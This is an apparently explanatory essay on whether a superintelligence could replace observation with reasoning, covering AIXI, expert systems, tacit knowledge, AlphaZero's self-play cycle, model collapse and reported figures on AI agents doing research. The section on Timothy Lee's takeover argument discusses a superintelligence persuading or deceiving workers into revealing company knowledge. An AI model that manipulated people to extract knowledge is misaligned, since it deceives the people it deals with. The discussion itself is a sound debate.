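A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and recalculates. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI more as a formal definition of an ideal agent than as an algorithm.

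AIXI explores without being separately instructed to. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it runs an experiment whenever it expects the benefit of knowing the result to outweigh what it gives up to get it, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough about its world. So even an agent that could think without limit would sometimes make observations. An ideal reasoner needs as few observations as possible, but that number can still be large.

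### What three frames of an apple leave open

Several theories can fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, so it includes general relativity before the first frame arrives. The important question is how much weight general relativity gets. Two theories that predict the data equally well keep their initial ratio of weights. If the program for general relativity is 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, it will have about a millionth of the weight until an observation distinguishes between them.

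A webcam is very unlikely to detect the difference between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. For an apple falling near the ground, their predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, while a webcam measures position to about one part in a thousand. The video would barely support even Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each moves less than a thousandth of the width of an atom over three frames of ordinary video. The video would look the same if masses did not attract each other and the room were on a rocket accelerating upwards. Einstein built general relativity on the principle that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from this kind of acceleration.

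A defender can answer that a picture contains much more than the apple's motion. Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit as a search through all universes with simple physics for ones that contain an Earth where something produces exactly these data. This search would reject physical laws under which apples, grass and cameras could never exist, even if those laws described the fall perfectly. That would make the data far more informative, but only for a reasoner that can simulate whole universes. The reasoner would also have to consider that somebody might have drawn the apple on a computer, in which case its motion might not result from gravity.

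Some questions are impossible for any reasoner to answer. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), point out that in chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow so fast that no level of intelligence makes detailed long-range forecasts possible.

### A preference for simplicity is also knowledge

The weights in Solomonoff's reasoner contain a strong assumption, that simple patterns are more likely, even though the reasoner seems to start with no information. This assumption is why it can learn from experience. A reasoner that treated every sequence of 101 ones and zeros as equally likely could learn nothing, however long it thought. After it had seen a hundred ones, two sequences would remain, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, and it would still consider them equally likely.

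What counts as simple depends on the programming language. For any string, however complicated, somebody could design a machine on which the shortest program for that string is one bit long. Changing the machine increases ℓ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other. That difference hardly matters over a billion observations. But if it is 10,000 bits, it could determine which theory leads after three frames, and Yudkowsky's argument is about cases with very little data.

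The problem is worse for an agent because its beliefs, unlike a predictor's, affect which data it receives. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that its optimality is relative to that choice. For example, if AIXI starts out nearly certain that leaving a room means losing all future reward, it will stay inside and never find out that it was wrong.

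*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends a "natural" machine, one without strange biases built in, but says that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that it learns which patterns to expect. That seems sensible and is close to Yudkowsky's account of Einstein, but it means that a reasoner can manage with little new data because it has already learned from a lot of data.

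### From the ideal to a real machine

Nobody can build AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's main paper on it, calls this the theory's major drawback. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can tell them apart from programs that are just slow. A time limit on each program solves this problem, but there are still too many programs to search. About 10^30 programs are 100 bits long, the length of about a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to test them all, and every extra bit would double the time.

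The guarantees also assume that a computable process generates the world. A world that contains another AIXI breaks this assumption, because no program can run AIXI. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that reason about others like themselves.

Defenders treat the ideal as a standard to approximate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* compares it to perfect chess, which requires a search through every possible game that no computer will ever complete. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a small part of the game tree and estimating the value of the positions it reached. This shows that an approximation can be superhuman even when the ideal is out of reach. The comparison is weaker evidence about data efficiency, because Deep Blue started with the rules and did not have to infer them from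 a few games.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a real machine would reach the ideal either. In *That Alien Message*, he writes that he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence, but he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. His argument needs only a machine that does much better than people, and a limit far above human performance would allow one. How close a machine can get to that limit depends on how much computation it takes to find good hypotheses, which the three essays don't estimate.

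Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining, which also teaches a system to predict what comes next, can be seen as approximating Solomonoff's method with limited computing power. The approximation improves with scale, and adding search and planning would give something closer to AIXI. A trained network also avoids the blind search through programs, where even steady gains in intelligence would require computing power to grow very rapidly. The researchers consider these arguments incomplete and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

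On this account, a language model does most of its learning in advance and may then need only a few observations to solve a new problem. This makes the view that reasoning can replace data more plausible for real machines but also more modest, since the model must first learn which hypotheses are worth considering. Experiments with vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, have begun to test the separate question of whether a model can then find a theory that its training text doesn't contain.

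## The view that knowledge has to be gathered from the world

Einstein needed few new observations because other physicists had already made so many. Critics of Yudkowsky's view think this dependence on earlier observation is normal. They think people usually get stuck because they lack a fact or a skill, and only rarely because nobody has thought hard enough. On this view, a superintelligence would soon use up what it could infer from existing knowledge and would then have to gather more.

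### Expert systems

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current situation with its goal, chose an action to reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. The method contained nothing specific to any subject, and it worked on logic exercises and small puzzles. Larger problems had too many possible sequences of actions to search. With ten options at each step, a problem eight steps deep has 100 million sequences (10^8), and a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps deeper in the same time. But a rule that rejects seven of the ten options at every step leaves only 6,561 sequences (3^8), which even a slow computer can check.

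Rules of this kind come from knowing the subject. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum saw their value in DENDRAL, a program he and colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. DENDRAL used a molecule's chemical formula and measurements of a sample to work out how its atoms are connected. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many candidate structures for the formula C20H43N remained as the program used more kinds of information. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts each reduction into bits of evidence.

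| Information used | Structures left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules for reading a mass spectrum, which records the weights of the molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for reading an NMR spectrum, which records how atoms respond to a magnetic field | 1 | 20.0 |

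Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that the builders would have needed about 43 million processors to get the same speed-up from hardware. Instead, the builders asked chemists how they solved the problem. Still, the 20 bits in the last row came partly from the chemists' rules and partly from the sample's measured spectrum. DENDRAL needed the rules to interpret the spectrum, and without the spectrum it could not have chosen between a million structures, however long it ran.

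MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules from specialists. The program took a possible conclusion, found every rule that could establish it, and checked the conditions of those rules, prompting the doctor for facts when necessary. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe this reasoning as simple and partly improvised. Yet in a blind test by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979, specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for each of five Stanford faculty members. Researchers later replaced the rules about infections (K in the earlier notation) with rules about lungs and kept the same reasoning program (c), and the resulting system could diagnose lung disease.

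Feigenbaum and his co-author Douglas Lenat generalised from these cases to what they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to a task. A system needs some minimum of knowledge even to state the problem. Beyond that minimum, each addition helps more than the last until the system reaches the level of an ordinary practitioner. After that, further knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules would be enough to reach the practitioner's level in many narrow tasks.

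They also proposed that intelligence requires no undiscovered method of reasoning, because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge. This makes the principle hard to refute, since any improvement in reasoning would count as more knowledge. DENDRAL and MYCIN support the narrower claim that a simple reasoner with the right rules can do expert work in chemistry and medicine.

### Writing knowledge in or letting systems learn it

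Expert systems failed abruptly outside their subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People avoid such mistakes by using common sense, so Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving a computer common sense too. They estimated that this would take under a million entries, 200 person-years of work and $50 million. They expected that once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and that it would eventually do its own research.

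The result was a project called Cyc. By 1995, a century of combined work had produced about a million hand-written axioms, according to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995). Cyc kept growing for decades but never became able to learn most things for itself. Language models later picked up a great deal of common sense by predicting text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled out that route, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' idle wishes. They seem to have been right that a capable system needs to know an enormous amount, but wrong that people would have to write the starting knowledge by hand.

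In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers have made this mistake for 70 years. In his account, they repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who use far more computation for search and learning. In the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost a speech recognition contest to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat those built on human strategy, and the same happened in Go 20 years later.

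In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton objects to people writing knowledge into systems, not to systems having it, so his argument doesn't refute the knowledge principle. He calls the world's complexity endless and wants AI that can discover things as people do. In chess and Go, a program can generate all the experience it needs from the rules, but the winning methods in speech and vision learned from huge collections of recordings and pictures that people had to make. It therefore matters for a superintelligence which knowledge is missing from every collection.

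### Tacit knowledge

In 1966, the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we know more than we can tell, a phrase that Turing Post applies to AI research. One of his examples was cycling. A rider stays upright by steering into each wobble along a curve whose sharpness is proportional to the lean divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it does not help anyone ride. A reasoner that knew physics could derive the formula but would still lack the details for a particular rider and bicycle, such as how quickly the arms respond and how much the frame flexes.

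The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar gap in physics. In the early 1970s, he interviewed scientists at British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Published papers described it, but nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written information alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who had not built one did not help.

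The builders were unaware of some of what they knew. The wires to one electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show the length of the wires. People who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without realising that it mattered. A reasoner with only the papers would lack this fact. It might suspect that wire length mattered, because longer wires slow down the electrical discharge, but it would suspect dozens of other factors too. It would have to build a laser or look at one to find out which of them mattered.

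A recent test of AI systems may show the same weakness. Turing Post reports that ASI-Bench gives them 60 research projects from eleven sciences with decreasing amounts of help, from a full written procedure to only the goal and the data. Scores fall sharply without the procedure, but little further as more help is removed. The systems may lack the know-how of experienced researchers. But a written procedure also supplies much of the plan, so the drop could equally come from weak planning, and human researchers would presumably score lower without a procedure too.

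A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog points out that people easily confuse tacit knowledge with the need to experiment. Somebody already has tacit knowledge, so a system could get it by watching that person or recording what they do, whereas an experiment is a way to learn something that nobody knows yet.

### Dispersed knowledge

Other knowledge is easy to put into words but scattered among millions of people. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed existed only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted by Luke Drago). One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes,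 the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without having to know why the price rose.

A reasoner without access to the world would lack facts about particular places and times that no general principle implies, such as how much room is left on a ship or how worn a certain machine is. If a ship could be carrying any of 1,024 equally likely loads, identifying the actual load takes ten bits of information, and a reasoner can only get those bits from the ship or from something that depends on it, such as a port's records.

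In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes how production-line workers under Japan's post-war Kaizen system received selected information about the whole process and used it to improve their own steps. Managers had to be selective because they could not teach every worker everything about making a car. That limit would hardly apply to an AI system, which could give each of its copies the full plans, but each copy would still need to see what was going wrong at its own machine.

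### Lee's argument about superintelligence

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied Hayek's reasoning to AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023). He argues that chess programs keep getting better with more computing power because chess has simple rules and no hidden information, but that most important tasks are different. A bright physics student might reach the frontier of the field after 20 textbooks but would not become superhuman after 200, because the other 180 contain little that is new. A more data-efficient AI would reach the frontier sooner, but it would then slow down too. Further progress would require trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb.

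Lee adds that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not interchangeable. Knowing about French literature doesn't help design a rocket. He therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best for chips, and he doesn't think any single system will be able to dominate. He accepts that people have no special ingredient and that AI may eventually surpass them at almost every cognitive task.

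The textbook example shows that reading has diminishing returns, but not that thinking does. A commenter on Understanding AI suggests that someone at the frontier of every field would probably have many new ideas, since real experts seldom know more than one or two fields. The recent proofs in mathematics also extended human knowledge without new observations, though Lee could reply that mathematics resembles chess. His point about French literature is weaker, because one network can store facts about both novels and rockets. His conclusion therefore depends on companies keeping their knowledge private.

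A superintelligence might persuade people to share what they know. Lee answers in the comments that much of this knowledge is spread in small pieces through an organisation, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words. He thinks a company would tell its staff to stop answering a stranger who kept asking oddly specific questions. Another commenter doubts this, given how often large organisations fall for fraudulent emails. The commenter seems right about documents and passwords, which a thief can take in one go, but workers can't reveal a skill they can't describe, even if an email fools them.

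Nick Bostrom gave Lee a different reply in an interview. A smarter designer who lacks some measurement could look for a design that works whatever its value, just as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This is probably the best answer to Lee, because it uses reasoning to avoid needing the missing knowledge. But it works only where such a design exists and the designer is free to choose it, which excludes problems like DENDRAL's, where the molecule to be identified was already fixed.

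In the comments, Lee and a critic also argue at length about whether an AI could skip physical testing. Lee says that even a million very fast AI engineers would have to build and test a rocket, because every practical simulation leaves things out and only a physical test can show whether they mattered. He adds that a supplier might have given the wrong specifications for a part. The critic replies that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, without watching prototypes collapse, and that an AI could use the records of all past tests. Both are right about their own examples. Skyscrapers use familiar materials with wide safety margins, so the old tests still apply, but past tests would be much less informative about a new type of rocket engine.

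### Learning from failure

Some writers on online forums go further than Lee and argue that people learn how to do things, as opposed to learning facts, only by trying and failing. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* claims that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow interaction with the real world. *Limits to Learning* draws a similar conclusion from human culture. It argues that copying what others have worked out is quick, but that learning slows to trial and error once there is nothing left to copy. It adds that a culture advances only if many people try and others imitate the few who succeed.

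*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a reply to this kind of argument, treats a skill as a set of rules of thumb that link a situation to an action likely to achieve a goal. If E is the structure of the environment and G is the goal, the best rules depend on nothing else:

rules of thumb = f(E, G)

Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game. Experience is useful only because it reveals E, and other sources of information could do that instead.

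One commenter objects that this assumes what people need experience to find out, since rocket engineers and drug developers don't start with a full description of E. Another gives the example of a pinball machine with a worn surface and damaged bumpers. A superintelligence might find every irregularity with a camera and a few dozen well-chosen shots, so it would not need thousands of games to master the machine. But if it had only a photograph of the table, it could not play at an expert level on its first try.

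In response, the post cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold found patterns in existing data that scientists had missed, so existing data might also contain enough information to design nanotechnology. That is possible, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years determining, and nobody has comparable records for machines that don't exist yet.

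The formula also does not account for how hard f is to compute. AlphaGo Zero started with the complete rules and still played 29 million games against itself to turn them into skill. Practice can reveal unknown facts or make known facts quick to use, and a computer can do the second kind of practice without interacting with the world. AlphaGo Zero made its own problems to learn from, which counts against the claim that they can come only from the real world.

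### The abstraction barrier

A system could have all the facts and still lack the concepts to make sense of them. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because somebody who experiences the world has to connect it to symbols first. Today's models learn mostly from text in which people have already made that connection. They may recombine human concepts faster than any person and remember more of them, yet be unable to form a concept such as force from raw observations.

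Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

General relativity is a demanding test, though, and a nearer target gives a different impression. By 1673, Kepler had published his law that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun, and Christiaan Huygens had published the rule for motion in a circle, which in modern terms gives an acceleration of v²/r at speed v. For a circular orbit, v = 2πr/T, so:

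T² = k × r³

acceleration = v²/r = 4π²r/T² = (4π²/k) × 1/r²

The planets' acceleration towards the Sun therefore falls with the square of their distance from it, which is a large part of Newton's law of gravity. Edmond Halley had found this relation by 1684, three years before Newton published his *Principia*. A model with the same books might find it too, but it would still have to infer that the force that holds the planets in orbit also pulls apples to the ground.

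For general relativity, the model would also lack observations that nobody had made, such as the small drift in Mercury's orbit and the behaviour of electricity and light. Without them, even the cleverest person alive in 1680 could not have found the theory. If the model failed, it would therefore be unclear whether it lacked the ability to form concepts or just the data. Any test on vintage language models has to address this problem. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, since it found strategies that no human had taught it. But people had supplied the board and the rules as symbols, so it never had to work out what counted as a stone in the world.

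Genewein and colleagues add an "embodied bottleneck". A system could propose physical laws at digital speed, but it would have to test them in the physical world, where chemical reactions take time, heavy objects move slowly, and organisms and weather are too complex to simulate accurately for long. The bottleneck does not depend on Lerchner's claims about experience. Even a machine that formed new concepts easily would face it, because several elegant theories can fit the same data.

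### Recording, practice and many copies

A machine could gather much of this missing knowledge for itself. Some tacit knowledge simply hasn't been written down. For example, a photograph of a working TEA laser next to a ruler would have shown how long the wires were. A system can also develop its own know-how where a computer can check the results. Readers of the Cosmos Institute's blog note that a machine can try and fail at a proof any number of times because a proof checker corrects it, whereas in biology it has mainly the tidy reports that people write afterwards.

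Simulation extends this to some physical skills. In 2019, OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, while constantly changing the friction, the size of the cube and other properties. The program then worked on a real hand, though it finished the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. Because it had learned to adapt to a wide range of friction, the researchers did not need the exact value, but they still had to know that friction mattered, which is the kind of fact that Collins's laser builders were missing.

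Many copies of an AI system can also gather experience at the same time and share it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company with enough hardware could multiply its AI researchers by 18 within hours or weeks. Hayek's shipper would be at a disadvantage against a system with a copy in every port. But the copies would need permission to be there, and access varies by field. The economist David Hugh-Jones expects AI to master areas of expertise slowly, one by one, rather than through sudden jumps in general ability.

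Extra copies help most when the experiments do not depend on each other. With enough laboratories, 1,600 copies could have tested all of Edison's filament materials in the time it takes to test one. But Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that a million researchers would not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because only a moderate number of experiments look promising at any time, and their results determine which ones to do next. If a discovery requires n rounds of experiments and each round takes at least time t, the discovery takes at least n × t, however many copies work on it. Better reasoning could still reduce n by choosing more informative experiments.

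## The view that knowledge and reasoning build each other up

A system that has reasoned its way to an answer can keep the answer, so it starts the next problem knowing more. Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the definitions of crystallised and fluid intelligence for AI, describes this as a knowledge production cycle. Stored knowledge guides the system's thinking. The system learns something new, either by thinking or by observing the result of an action, then stores it and begins again. If this view is right, a superintelligence's knowledge would come largely from its earlier reasoning, and it would reason well largely because of that knowledge.

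When the system stores results by retraining its network, the aim of each round is

P(K_new, ε) ≈ P(K_old, C)

After retraining, the system does almost immediately what used to take all the thinking it could do. If thinking longer still produces better results, another round of retraining can improve the system further. The cycle ends when more thinking no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on a perfect player's instant move. Every round also uses computing power.

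### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero completed the cycle

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 started from human knowledge. DeepMind trained one network to predict expert players' moves, then improved it through games against itself. It trained another network to predict who would win those games. DeepMind added the tree search only after both networks were trained, so the search improved AlphaGo's play without improving the networks.

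AlphaGo Zero put the search inside the training, in a procedure that Silver and colleagues describe roughly as follows.

1. The network starts with random weights, so the program knows only the rules.
2. In each position, the program runs its search and records what share of the visits each move received. These shares, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p.
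3. The program picks a move according to π and continues, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The program stores every position together with its π and z.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π, and the network's forecast of the result, v, closer to z. The new network guides the next games.

Step 5 reduces the following error, where the sum runs over the possible moves a:

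error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 1,000 of its 1,600 visits on that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 62.5%, the share of visits that move received. When a similar position comes up again, the search explores the move early and has more visits left for the positions that follow.

The program's knowledge began as the rules, became a temporary store of positions and results, and ended up in the network's weights. The early network's judgements were worthless, but the rules gave the correct result of every finished game. The program could therefore learn, without any human games, to recognise positions that were nearly won, then positions that led to those, and so on back towards the opening.

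Training on human games might even have held AlphaGo Zero back. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a beginner. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer variations that no professional had known.

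The method also worked in other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a version called AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its games. One chip would have needed more than two years. AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings without help. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its neural network needed much more computation to evaluate each position, but the network's knowledge let AlphaZero ignore most of the moves that Stockfish had to check.

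### Improving the reasoning procedure

People chose AlphaZero's search procedure, network design and learning rule, and these stayed the same while its weights changed throughout training. Cotton-Barratt describes a separate cycle in which a system improves the procedure it thinks with. This is closer to Good's idea of machines that design better machines. In the notation used earlier, the knowledge production cycle improves K, while this one improves what the system can do with a given K.

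Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an extreme example, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Genewein and colleagues note that it would need complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. Existing systems are more modest. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose and improve programs. The system has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in running a neural network.

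Cotton-Barratt expects a system to go through many rounds of ordinary knowledge production before it finds a fundamentally better way to think. The history of AI research fits this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

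They divide recursive improvement, in which AI helps produce better AI, into three kinds and compare each to a way humans became more capable.

- Genetic improvement changes code, network designs and chips, much as evolution changed human genes.
- Memetic improvement adds to the papers, proofs, software tools and training data that later systems can use, as human culture does.
- Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources to do the same work, and the group can spend the savings on more members and further specialisation.

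The knowledge production cycle is memetic improvement, and AlphaZero is the report's own example of it. Improving the reasoning procedure is part of genetic improvement, which also includes better hardware. Cotton-Barratt's account has no equivalent of cooperative improvement, though this clearly mattered for people. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Its importance for AI is less clear so far, because today's "specialist" agents are often the same model with different instructions and gain mainly from working in parallel.

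Human genes change so slowly that recent gains in human ability have come mostly from culture. AI developers can change a program in an afternoon, so changes to the program itself could contribute much more to AI progress than genetic changes did in human history.

### A future library and a naive genius

Cotton-Barratt imagines two lopsided systems, both admittedly unrealistic. One reasons roughly as well as the best language models of early 2025 but has the knowledge of a civilisation a few hundred years ahead of ours. The other is a naive genius with an IQ of around 300 that knows only what people knew in the year 600.

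In its first week, the system with the library would be far more useful for most purposes. If someone asked for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, it could probably look up a drug and how to make it. Some instructions would assume equipment that doesn't exist yet, and others would leave out tacit knowledge, as the published papers on the TEA laser did. Over ten years, people could build the missing equipment, using each machine to make the next. The system would probably add little to the library by itself, unless the library covered AI. A few more centuries of AI research would presumably include designs for much better reasoners, so the system could help people build a genius fairly soon. A test of what knowledge can do alone would therefore have to exclude the books on AI.

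Mathematics would be the best use of the genius's first week. It would have Euclid's geometry and Indian place-value numerals, and could get from there to algebra and calculus by thought alone. In astronomy, it could use Ptolemy's second-century records to work out that the planets probably go round the Sun. It would have more trouble with the shape of their orbits. Kepler gave up on circles because of an error of 8 arcminutes in the predicted position of Mars, and Ptolemy's observations were only accurate to about 10 arcminutes. In medicine, the genius might suspect that invisible creatures cause disease, but it could not deduce which mould kills them.

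Its progress over ten years would depend on whether it can store what it learns. Suppose it makes 100 discoveries, each of which takes a day and relies on all the earlier ones. It finishes in 100 days if it keeps its results, but if it forgets everything after each discovery, it has to repeat the whole chain every time, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 days, or nearly 14 years. A genius that could store its results and had people to grind lenses and run trials for it might well have microscopes and vaccines within the decade. Further progress would depend mostly on how fast those people could work.

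The comparison supports Cotton-Barratt's claim that stored knowledge would still matter even for a system that could work everything out again. Cotton-Barratt also thinks AI could transform the world without strongly superhuman reasoning, if enough copies reasoned at about the level of human experts and stored what they found.

### How far the cycle has got in AI research

In early 2025, Cotton-Barratt judged that language models were on the borderline of completing the cycle. Developers were already training models on reasoning that other models had written, but the models rarely discovered anything new and useful to people. Models have since made such discoveries in mathematics. Discoveries in AI research are especially important because developers can use them directly in the next model.

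The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often AI agents finished research tasks without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

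Doubling the success rate matters more for long projects than for single tasks. If a project needs five tasks in a row, each succeeds independently, and nobody corrects the failures, a system with a 23% success rate per task completes about one project in 1,550. At 46%, it completes about one in 50, which is 32 times as many, but most projects still go unfinished without human help.

Part of the increase may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can also contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

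People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

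These figures measure how much work agents do, not how fast models improve. According to Infobae, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The cycle therefore already seems to be speeding up AI research, though with people still involved at most stages.

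### Feedback outside games

Most subjects lack rules like those of Go that determine which answers are right. Cotton-Barratt thought that weak feedback and the huge number of things to try held language models back. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that recursive improvement could stall or make systems worse if good tests don't become available as quickly as the systems improve.

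One reply is that AI can help with the testing. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed breaking a hard task into parts that weaker models can handle, then using the combined result to train a stronger model. This works only if the task can be split, and grading answers above human level is still unsolved in many fields. The cycle will therefore probably run fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. AI research has many of these, since a researcher can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing is much harder.

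### Training on a model's own output

A model that learns repeatedly from its own output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose that 1% of texts contain a certain unusual idea, and that each new model learns from 100 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the idea, in which case no later model will learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of AI-generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible.

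Unlike the simplest version of this process, the knowledge production cycle stores the results of extended thinking instead of a model's first attempts, and it can check them before storing them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of checking in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without a filter, the pictures degraded badly. When a separate checker removed poor ones, the generator improved until its digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

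Yi and colleagues derive a limit to this improvement for a simple statistical model. After many rounds of retraining, the learner's estimate converges to the checker's. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 10.5, and the learner starts at 8. Retraining first moves the learner closer to 10, then past it to 10.5. A learner that started at 9.8 would end up less accurate than it began. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of the game determine the winner without error.

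Keeping the original human data also helps. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which adding real data to generated data prevented collapse, though it also cites studies that found limits or reversals in self-improvement. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites results in which checked AI-generated data was sometimes better for training than the full human-written set. Model collapse is therefore a strong objection to careless retraining, but a much weaker one to a cycle with a reliable checker. If the checker is itself a flawed model, the system may learn the checker's mistakes.

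### Research that gets harder

Even with perfect checking, each discovery may take more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The 18-fold rise in chip researchers mentioned earlier kept the number of transistors on a chip growing at about 35% a year, while each researcher's productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

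Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute the interpretation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They find that companies are getting more patents for a given amount of research, while growth has slowed after accounting for patents. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so both findings can be true. The knowledge production cycle depends on how much each discovery improves the next round, so a growing number of patents doesn't help if each one achieves less.

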